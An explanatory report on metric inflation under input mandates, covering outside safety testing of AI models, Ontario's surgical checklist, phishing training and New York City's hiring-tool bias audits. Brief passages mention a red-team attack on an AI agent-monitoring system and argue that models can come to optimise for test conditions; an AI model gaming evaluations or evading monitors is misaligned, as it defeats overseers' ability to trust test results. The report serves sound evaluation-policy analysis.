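# How compliance metrics for AI safety can rise without safety improving when rules require inputs instead of outcomes

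## What a compliance rate counts, and how a mandate can raise it

A compliance metric measures how far organisations meet a requirement. Regulators, buyers and company boards rely on such metrics when they want safety but cannot observe it directly. They count, for example, the hospitals that use a surgical checklist, the employees who have finished a security course, or the AI developers who let outsiders test a model before its release. Most compliance metrics are compliance rates, which give the share of some set, called the denominator, that meets the requirement.

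What these rates count is usually an input: something an organisation does, holds or spends for the sake of safety, such as an audit, a training course, a review step or a budget. The outcome is the result the rule exists for, such as fewer injuries, breaches, unlawful rejections or dangerous failures. A legal rule or a purchase condition that requires an input, and that an organisation meets once the input is present, is an input mandate. Rule-makers have a sound reason to like input mandates. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a test took place, and may wait years to learn whether it prevented anything. (A rule can also set the result and leave the means to the organisation, which brings measurement problems of its own.)

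An input mandate can raise the compliance rate simply by making the input a legal requirement. Metric inflation is a rise in a compliance metric without a matching improvement in the outcome, and it can happen even when everyone reports honestly.

Outside safety testing of AI models is a good example of an input that is already moving from voluntary to mandatory. In such a test, an independent organisation probes a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer releases it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) collects developers' hedged promises about this testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. In Illinois,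 SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

### The arithmetic of a testing mandate

In this invented example, 100 developers each release the same number of models. Forty of them voluntarily pay for an outside test, and 5% of their releases fail seriously. The other 60 do not test, and 15% of their releases fail seriously. The overall failure rate is (40 × 5% + 60 × 15%) ÷ 100, or 11%. The compliance rate, if calculated, would be 40%.

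Now the government makes the test compulsory and all 100 developers obey, so compliance rises to 100%. The effect on failures depends on how much the test helps the 60 firms that had not wanted it. If the new tests close a share *k* of the ten-point gap in failure rates, and the original 40 firms carry on as before, the failure rate among the 60 becomes 15 − 10*k* per cent and the overall rate becomes 11 − 6*k* per cent.

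| Effect of the new tests | *k* | Failure rate among the 60 | Overall failure rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They close the whole gap | 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| They close half the gap | 0.5 | 10% | 8% | 100% |
| They are perfunctory | 0 | 15% | 11% | 100% |

The same sixty-point rise in compliance could accompany a fall in the overall failure rate from 11% to 5%, as an official who reads the old correlation as cause would expect, or no fall at all. The failure rate could also rise. If, to run the test, the 60 developers cut safety work that nobody counts, which is substitution, *k* becomes negative. If their failure rate climbed to 17%, the overall rate would be 12.2%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, name the two bad cases. Under a weak Goodhart's law, pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, and under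 a strong one it does harm. In their formal model, which case applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between metric and goal, and harm becomes possible when very large discrepancies are not vanishingly rare.

The correlation misled because the 5% failure rate belongs to developers who chose to be tested. Perhaps they had cautious managers, a large security team, or demanding customers, any of which would lower the failure rate with or without an outside test. The observed ten-point gap is therefore the effect of testing on those who test plus the gap that would exist if nobody tested. If tests do nothing, the careful 40 would have failed in 5% of releases anyway. If tests lower the failure rate by five points, the careful 40 would have failed in 10% of releases without them, and carefulness accounts for the rest of the gap. The data from before the mandate fit both possibilities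 equally well. The mandate removes the selection that produced the gap, since careful and careless developers now both test.

Even if a better study of the volunteers showed that testing caused the whole ten-point difference, it would not follow that *k* equals 1. The volunteers may have gained so much because they read the report and fixed the problems it described, while a developer who buys the test to satisfy an inspector may file the report unread. The effect of testing on volunteers is therefore a poor guide to its effect on developers who are required to test.

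The word "tested" also stops being a useful signal. Before the mandate, every tested developer was one of the careful 40. Afterwards, a buyer who picks a tested developer has a 40% chance of getting one of them. If the new tests are perfunctory, a buyer who still assumes that "tested" means "fails 5% of the time" will underestimate the risk from the other 60 developers by a factor of three.

A mandate phased in gradually can appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose the rule reaches only 30 of the 60 reluctant developers in its first year, and their tests do not reduce failures. The tested group now has 70 members and a failure rate of (40 × 5% + 30 × 15%) ÷ 70, or about 9.3%, while the untested 30 are still at 15%. Somebody could publish that difference of nearly six points as evidence that the mandate works, although the overall rate has stayed at 11%. Only a comparison of the newly tested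 developers with their own earlier record, or with similar developers the rule has not yet reached, would reveal the mistake. The second comparison is no longer possible once the rule covers everyone.

The value of *k* in practice depends largely on how deep the test goes, and present tests vary a great deal. In most outside evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator uses a version of the model through a remote software interface and cannot see the developer's internal systems. A closer look can find real faults. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the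 company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A rule that asks only whether an outsider has assessed the developer would count shallow and deep assessments alike. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues worry that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise", and they describe expanding the supply of auditors quickly without losing quality as a challenge. That challenge applies directly to the example, where the number of developers needing tests jumps from 40 to 100.

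So a low *k* is a reasonable guess for a mandate that doesn't specify depth, though the METR result is evidence that it need not be zero. Finding out what *k* is requires counting failures after release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that far more resources go into assessing systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards. Without data from after release, an outside observer can't tell the three rows of the table apart.

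### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he made the remark now known as Goodhart's law. He wrote in a 1975 paper that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*). The paper was about a new approach to monetary management that the UK authorities had adopted in 1971. In the reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) described the experience of operating that approach as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

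*Goodhart's law* (2018) is a first-person account, apparently Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, that a central-banking blog reposted without a byline. Central banks trying to control inflation needed an intermediate target, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had targeted. The writer calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. He adds, as most later versions do not, that authorities often want to show that they have hit their targets and may tolerate manipulation that they can see. In the developers' example, the regulator who announces 100% compliance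 also benefits from the figure.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. She observed that the audits focused less on students' education than on what the universities provided for it, that is, on inputs.

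Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was set up to track (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Campbell's examples included police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some raised their rate by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved the case. The justice process suffered too, since burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to old burglaries, perhaps including some they had not committed. Applied to AI testing, Campbell's law predicts that the "tested" label will become uninformative and that testing itself will change, as evaluators who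 used to look for faults find that their new customers want a pass.

### Four mechanisms, and which of them the example shows

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Here the goal is fewer serious failures, the proxy is whether a developer has had an outside test, and the optimiser is the regulator or buyer who pushes the proxy up. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

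*Regressional Goodhart* arises because no proxy is exact. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart to handle, because one can discount the metric in advance. The effect is minor in the developers' example, where some of the 40 volunteers may have tested only because an investor insisted, and a buyer who selects on testing would select them too.

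*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes a metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal does not hold. One of the paper's illustrations is an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The example here is similar, because the data came from a period when 40% of developers tested, all voluntarily and with more than enough evaluators available, while the mandate raises testing to 100%, a level nobody has observed.

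*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the outcome. A single buyer who selects tested developers changes nobody's behavior and gets suppliers who fail 5% of the time. A government that makes every developer test intervenes by setting the metric directly and leaving everything else unchanged, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything more. In the developer example, carefulness caused both testing and low failure rates, and the mandate produces testing without the carefulness. The 11% row shows the result when the mandate adds no carefulness at all.

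*Adversarial Goodhart* requires an agent with its own goals. The regulator creates an incentive, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant. The paper's best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a perhaps legendary episode in colonial India, when the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In safety testing, the overlooked cause is how thorough the tests are. While testing was voluntary, most tests were presumably serious, and nobody had reason to record how serious. Once the law rewards developers for running any test at all, 60 developers have a motive to look for the easiest test that counts. AI may add its own version of the problem, because the system being tested can also adapt. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that models can come to optimise for test conditions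 without anyone directing them to.

The best policy depends on whether the causal or the adversarial mechanism is keeping safety from improving. If developers are buying shallow tests, a rule that specifies depth should help. If they are buying thorough tests but lack the staff or the will to act on the findings, such a rule will make the tests more expensive and leave the failure rate about the same.

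### Fraud, non-compliance and badly chosen legal terms

Metric inflation is easily confused with fraud and open refusal. If 20 of the 60 reluctant developers forge their test reports, the published compliance rate is 100% but the true rate is 80%. A regulator can detect this fraud by checking the reports against the evaluators' records. If the 20 openly refuse to test, the rate is 80%, everyone knows it, and the remedy is enforcement. In metric inflation, all 100 developers have done what the rule requires and the published rate is accurate. Checking will not lower it, and stricter enforcement raises compliance rates. The same is true of relabelling, where a developer calls an existing activity by the name of the required input. For example, a developer might report a consultant's yearly visit as the outside test, and the report is true if the rule defines the test loosely enough.

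Some cases lie near the border between cheating and adapting to a measure. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. This was deliberate cheating, but Issues in Science and Technology uses it to illustrate adaptation to a measuring regime instead of to the aim behind it. The test results were real, but the car behaved that way only during tests.

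*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, describes a related problem. It borrows the term "misspecification" from AI research, where it means that a system pursues an easily measured stand-in for what its designers wanted. A legal rule is misspecified when it "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade the parties to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union developed missiles that came down before completing a full circle, which did not count as being in orbit. The American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital recorders under a definition that left out music on computer hard drives, so an early mp3 player escaped it. Nevada's 2011 definition of an autonomous vehicle was too broad. It included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature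 had to replace the law.

None of these cases involved a compliance rate. Misspecification is a poor fit between a rule's words and its purpose, while metric inflation is a poor fit between a number and an outcome. The two can occur together. On the article's broad definition, a testing mandate that leaves failures at 11% is misspecified, and the term at fault is "outside test". But a buyer's questionnaire can inflate a metric without any law. A rule can also be worth having even if its compliance rate misleads. The article, following the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, points out that a speed limit of 55 is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some driving below 55 is dangerous. Similarly, the three-point drop in failures in the 8% row of the table may well justify the mandate, but 100% compliance would not mean the problem was solved. The article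 advises writing a rule's purpose into its text partly to stop officials from treating the proxy as an end in itself.

### The other meaning of "input-based"

An input mandate requires inputs to safety, such as an audit or a training course. In AI policy, "input-based regulation" often has a different meaning. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues for a pivot to "input-based policy", meaning rules on the inputs to AI. These rules would target the companies that build AI models and the control of data, computing power and models, instead of each product and its effects. He objects that under product rules, harms are counted in one domain at a time, with no way to weigh them against benefits elsewhere.

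The most common rule of the kind Leicht describes is the compute threshold, which covers models based on how much computation was used to train them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data. A threshold like this determines which developers a rule covers, not what they must do to comply, and a developer can't improve its safety score by using more or less computing power.

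Thresholds can fail too, though typically for a different reason. The United States once restricted exports of supercomputers by their theoretical speed, a measure that became outdated mainly because computers improved. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the government had to raise the limit from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2000 as ordinary machines caught up, and by the late 1990s buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers.

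Under either kind of rule, a compliance rate can rise because its denominator shrinks. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 developers tested before any mandate. If the government raises its compute threshold so that 20 of the non-testers fall outside the rule, the compliance rate rises from 40% to 50% (40 of 80), even though no developer has run an additional test.

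## Two mandates whose results were measured: surgical checklists and security training

Rules that require outside tests of AI models are recent, and few people count failures after release, so nobody can yet estimate *k*, the share of the gap between tested and untested developers that a compulsory test would close. Compliance and outcomes were both measured for two hospital mandates. The Canadian province of Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. A health system in California required yearly security training of its staff and ran an experiment on a second kind of training alongside it. In both cases the compliance rate and the outcome come from separate records. Ontario's hospitals reported their own checklist use, for instance, but the death counts came from administrative health data collected for other purposes.

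### From eight hospitals to a province

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team reviews at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before leaving the operating room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and check that the patient has had any antibiotics that are due. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, each in a different city, including Seattle, Toronto and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients from before the checklist with 3,955 from after it, according to a digest of the paper by the website Psych Safety. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

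That is a large effect for a 19-item checklist. The World Health Organization estimated that using it worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks of the paper's publication.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish the share of their operations in which they had used a checklist. The rule did not require them to use a checklist, but having to publish the rate gave them a reason to want a high rate. In January 2011 the national accreditation body made the checklist a required practice. Of the 101 hospitals in the later study, 37 began using a checklist in April 2010, the first month the published figures cover.

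Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had started using a surgical safety checklist. For each hospital, they compared two three-month windows, one ending three months before the checklist was introduced and the other beginning three months after. There were 109,341 operations in the earlier windows and 106,370 in the later ones. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses, the type of operation, and whether it was an emergency.

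Hospitals reported 92% compliance with the checklist in April to June 2010 and at least 98% afterwards. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. No single hospital had a significant change in mortality, while six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

Ontario's result was not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The estimated odds of death after the checklist were 0.91 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That range includes a fall of up to a fifth and a slight rise, but not the 47% reduction in the eight pilot hospitals. If the pilot's reduction is taken as the full effect, the best estimate of *k* for Ontario is about 0.2, and the interval runs from about 0.4 to slightly below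 zero. Even the best estimate may overstate the checklist's effect, because surgical outcomes tend to improve over time anyway.

Ontario's inpatients died at a rate close to the pilot's, and the drop in their death rate, from 1.71% before the checklist to 1.58% after, was not significant either. Deaths are rare in outpatient procedures, which made up 61% of Ontario's operations, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason Ontario saw no significant drop.

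The published compliance rate has barely changed. On the *Surgical Safety Checklist* page of Health Quality Ontario, the agency that now publishes it, the provincial figure stayed between 98.4% and 99.3% from 2018 to 2023. In the first half of 2023, more than 50 hospital sites reported exactly 100.0%, while the University of Ottawa Heart Institute reported 77.0%. The heart institute may have been careless about checklists, or it may have been strict about what it counted as a complete one. The table doesn't show which, so a patient who used it to choose a hospital might avoid the one that reported most honestly. The agency also warns that few hospitals submitted data for 2024 and 2025, so the average for those years is based on less data.

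### Recorded use and observed use

In Ontario a coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, decides whether the team has completed the checklist. Other researchers have watched or recorded operations to check how well such entries match what teams do.

Salgado, Barber and Danic put a digital audio recorder in the operating rooms of a US hospital and scored each checklist against a standard. The hospital had previously reported 97.6% compliance. The recordings showed a precisely executed checklist 73.6% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a hospital safety newsletter. The hospital's figure was too high, but staff still executed the checklist precisely in most operations.

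The checklist is compulsory in the UK's National Health Service. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) describes high compliance rates in hospitals' own audits there, but direct observations that suggested weaker practice. The researchers observed 294 operations and recorded whether the team attempted the pause before the incision, which is the most a ticked form can show. They also recorded whether the team communicated every item, whether everyone was present and whether people took an active part.

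In 2012, Levy and colleagues found poor adherence to individual checklist items at a specialist children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced and publicised the checklist, according to PSNet's *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 13 compliance studies, in which teams began the checklist in more than 90% of operations but varied widely in how often they finished it. They did worst on the final part, before leaving the operating room, which they performed less than half the time. A compliance rate based on checklists begun will therefore be much higher than one based on checklists finished.

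A lower death rate among patients whose surgical teams completed the whole checklist does not show that full completion saves lives. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Among those patients, the odds of death were about a quarter of what they had been before the checklist (an odds ratio of 0.23). Where teams completed it partly or not at all, the odds had not fallen. Urbach and colleagues, who report these figures, think selection explains much of the contrast. Teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so the completed forms belong disproportionately to patients who would have survived anyway. Selection also made the volunteers in the testing example misleading. An official who saw the Dutch figures might demand 100% completion and expect deaths to fall by three-quarters,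 but the data don't support that expectation.

### Replies to the Ontario study

Critics blamed the implementation. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the paper, doubted the hospitals' compliance figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Others argued that Ontario's teams had adopted the checklist grudgingly and that the study ended too soon to detect the benefits.

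*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) answered the critics that December. It pointed out that the Ontario study had used the same before-and-after method as the studies that found large benefits, yet few critics had considered that the checklist might be less effective than those studies suggested. Before-and-after studies are prone to overstate effects, and the claimed benefit was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's components. Many of those components were also old. Accreditors had long required Ontario's hospitals to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity, and monitoring blood oxygen had been standard care for decades. If teams were already doing these things, part of the rise to 98% was existing practice recorded under a new name.

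The critics are probably right that hospitals over-reported checklist use, given the recordings and observations elsewhere. Over-reporting explains why the metric was too high but only partly explains why deaths did not fall, because a hospital with a true rate of 70% should still show some of the benefit. The objection that the study period was too short is weaker than it sounds, because longer and shorter periods gave similar results. But a study published in early 2014 could not show what happens after a team has used a checklist for five or ten years.

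The objection that matters most for mandates is that hospitals adopted the checklist grudgingly, and the Ontario data allow a rough test of it. The researchers assumed that hospitals which started early were more enthusiastic, and compared those that began before, around and after April 2010. The early starters did no better. Some of them may only have been preparing for an expected reporting rule. Still, if willingness made the difference, one would expect the early starters to show some advantage.

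The strongest evidence for the critics came from South Carolina, where researchers invited every hospital to join a voluntary twelve-step programme. The 14 hospitals that completed it performed about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) compared deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery at these hospitals with deaths elsewhere in the state. The rate fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at the 14 hospitals, and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the other 44 (Mathias, 2017). The study estimated the difference at 22%.

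| Study | How the hospitals came to the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | 8 hospitals in a research project | 1.5% | 0.8% | None |
| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | 101 hospitals under a public reporting rule | 0.71% | 0.65% | None |
| Haynes and colleagues, 2017 | 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme | 3.38% | 2.84% | 44 hospitals, 3.50% to 3.71% |

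(The levels differ between rows mostly because the patients do. Only the changes are worth comparing.)

The comparison group makes this a better design than either earlier study. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the two groups' death rates had followed the same trend before the programme, which is evidence against the idea that the 14 hospitals had been improving faster all along. But these hospitals finished a demanding twelve-step programme, and managers able to do that may have been improving other things in the same three years. A matching trend before 2010 can't rule that out. Atul Gawande, one of the researchers behind both the 2009 and the 2017 studies, said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists "won't" reduce deaths "if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box". The South Carolina result fits his view, but it could also be explained by good hospitals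 being the ones that finish programmes.

Scotland introduced the checklist in all its acute surgical hospitals, keen and reluctant alike, as part of a national safety programme. Ramsay and colleagues (2019) followed admissions from 2000 to 2014, so the complaint about short study periods does not apply. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports their findings. Surgical mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement. The study cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the rest of the safety programme.

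Even good implementation does not guarantee fewer deaths. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes a US study by Tillman and colleagues (2013) of 6,935 operations. The hospital added team training, monitoring and coaching, which covered everything the critics said Ontario lacked. Mortality was 0.9% before and 1.0% after, though this comparison is imprecise because so few patients died. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%.

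On balance the checklist probably does some good. PSNet's note on the South Carolina study cites randomised trials, not yet available when the Ontario study was written, in which checklists reduced complications and deaths. It also calls the results in ordinary practice mixed. The safest reading for Ontario is that the checklist had a small benefit at most. Compliance there rose from nothing to nearly 100%, but that rate did not show how small the benefit was.

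### Security training at a Californian health system

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers commonly train staff against them in two ways. Annual awareness training is a set of videos and quizzes that every employee must complete. In embedded training, the employer sends fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Employers use this training partly to change behaviour and partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. The US health department recommends both kinds to medium and large healthcare organisations.

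Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied both at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Their data cover 19,789 full-time employees and eight monthly rounds of fake emails in 2023. The emails used ten lures, such as a shared document or a notice about a traffic ticket. The health system assigned each employee at random to one of five groups for the whole study. Anyone who clicked the link failed that round. Four groups got different versions of the teaching page, which was either generic or tailored to the email and either static or interactive. The fifth group saw only an error message.

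Trained employees' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The modeled relative reduction was 9.5%, and the study was large enough that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference was much smaller than the differences between lures. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

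(An employer without a control group could therefore report a steep fall in clicks just by sending easier emails each month.)

The compulsory annual training is closer to what a regulator would count. On average, 83.7% of employees were up to date with it when a fake email reached them, which is the compliance rate. Being up to date had no detectable connection with clicking. Employees who had finished the course within the previous month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before, and time since training had no significant effect in a model that controlled for the lure, the month and past failures.

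This second finding is weaker than the first, because the health system did not randomise the annual course and had no group that never took it. The study would therefore miss a permanent benefit, because recent and earlier trainees would look the same. Earlier experiments make a permanent benefit unlikely, since scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their old level within four or five months, or within one month in another study. A benefit that faded like that should have produced a difference between January's trainees and last year's, but there was none. Clicks are also only a stand-in for breaches, since the study did not track whether people went on to type in a password.

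The embedded training achieved so little mostly because employees closed the page. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees clicked the button that marks the training as complete in only 24% of sessions. If the health system had counted training pages delivered, every employee in the four training groups who clicked a simulated phishing link would have been recorded as trained.

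Employees who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received the same material and did not complete it. This would support requiring completion if the training caused the difference, but the researchers are unsure whether the interactive page taught people or whether conscientious people were more likely to finish it. They lean towards teaching, because people who completed the static page did no better afterwards, and if careful people were simply more likely to finish, this group should have done better too. That argument is not conclusive, because the button on the interactive page appeared only after an employee had answered every question. Finishing it therefore took more patience than finishing the static page, and would have selected more strictly for careful people. With static pages, each further session an employee completed was associated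 with an 18.5% higher likelihood of failing, which does not support a rule that counts completions.

Other trials found similar or worse results. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied about 14,000 people at a large company for 15 months and showed the training page to half of them. In the untrained half, 647 employees fell for two or more fake emails, compared with 801 in the trained half. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found a benefit, but they traced it to the regular reminder that phishing exists and found that the content of the lesson added nothing. Employees who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well, and even the most susceptible participants said the material was no help. The training also left some employees overconfident.

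Training takes staff time and money, and the industry that sells it is worth billions of dollars. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money might do better with technical protection, such as physical security keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. They don't show that UC San Diego Health gave up any such protection to pay for training. But an organisation whose regulator or insurer counts trained employees and not security keys has a standing reason to spend on training instead of the keys.

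### What willing adopters had that compelled ones lacked

The low return has a different cause in each case. The usual kind of phishing training produced only a 1.7-point gain among employees picked at random, so there was little benefit for a mandate to reduce, and enforcement could not make the gain large. The evidence that Ho and colleagues review suggests that making the embedded training mandatory does not improve it, and they worry that people who must complete a course learn to complete it without engaging. The checklist is the better test of compulsion, because it seems to work in some hospitals.

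Training programmes cannot fully explain the difference between South Carolina's 14 hospitals and Ontario's 101, because 97 of the Ontario hospitals had used some special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist. Had the ministry required one, compliance with that rule would have been 96%. The more likely explanations are harder to record on a form. The South Carolina programme took hospitals through twelve steps, sought the "active engagement" of staff in the roll-out, and ran joint teaching events for the participating hospitals. Ontario required no formal team training and no standard way of introducing the checklist, and nobody outside the operating room checked how teams used it.

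A rule can address these problems. Rogers, Kao and colleagues, who had found poor adherence in the children's hospital, reported in a follow-up study that several measures together improved it (*Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, 2014). Deaths fell under Scotland's programme even though it covered unwilling hospitals as well as willing ones. An input mandate can therefore work when hospitals change what their teams do in the operating room. But compliance figures can't show whether they have, because a hospital that rethought its routine and one that just printed a form both report 99%.

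It is still unclear how much of the difference between South Carolina and Ontario comes from implementation and how much from the kind of hospital that volunteers. The Ontario researchers proposed a stepped-wedge trial to find out. In such a trial, every hospital eventually adopts the checklist, but the starting dates are random, so the hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison for those that have begun. Ontario's hospitals chose their own starting dates between June 2008 and September 2010. If the ministry had assigned those dates at random, the same rollout would have shown what the checklist does in hospitals that had not volunteered to use it.

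## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Ontario's published rate did not show how little the surgical checklist had done there, but at least everyone knew which hospitals performed surgery and so belonged in the denominator. Under New York City's rule on hiring software, employers largely decide for themselves whether they belong in the denominator. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law requires an input, the audit, and the outcome it is meant to produce is less discrimination against applicants. Wright and colleagues (2024) describe the law in *Null Compliance* as the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and it came years before Illinois ordered yearly audits of frontier developers.

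### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. It calls such software an automated employment decision tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, considers a tool to substantially assist human judgment if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached by other means.

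The law does not cover employers who only search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published days before enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers people once they have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion.

An employer with a covered tool must hire an auditor who does not work for the employer or the software's maker and has no financial interest in either. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website and repeat the audit every year. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that the tool will assess them. An employer that skips a step faces a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The software's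 maker has no duties under the law, although it may arrange an independent audit of its product.

### What the audit calculates

The auditor starts with the selection rate, the share of applicants in a category whom the tool moves forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most-selected category gives the impact ratio, a definition that Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* takes from the city's regulations. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. (For a tool that scores people instead of picking them, scoring rates take the place of selection rates.)

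In this invented example, an employer's software screens 1,000 applicants and passes 360 of them to a recruiter.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 196 | 39.2% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 164 | 32.8% | 0.84 |
| White | 600 | 228 | 38% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 132 | 33% | 0.87 |
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.95 |
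| White women | 300 | 108 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.70 |

American regulators and courts have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. The ratios for women and for Black applicants are above 0.8, but the ratio for Black women is well below it. The required calculation can therefore reveal a real problem that an auditor would miss by looking at sex and race separately.

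The audit can also miss disparities. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If 15 Native American applicants had joined the thousand, they would have been about 1.5% of the total, and the audit could have omitted them even if the software had rejected all 15. Under this rule, auditors left out a fifth of the impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, mostly ratios for indigenous groups. Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data, even when they hire for different kinds of job. If larger firms with better ratios supplied most of the pool, the 0.70 in the table could rise above 0.8 in the published summary. An employer with too little data of its own may use test data instead, for which the department has set no requirements.

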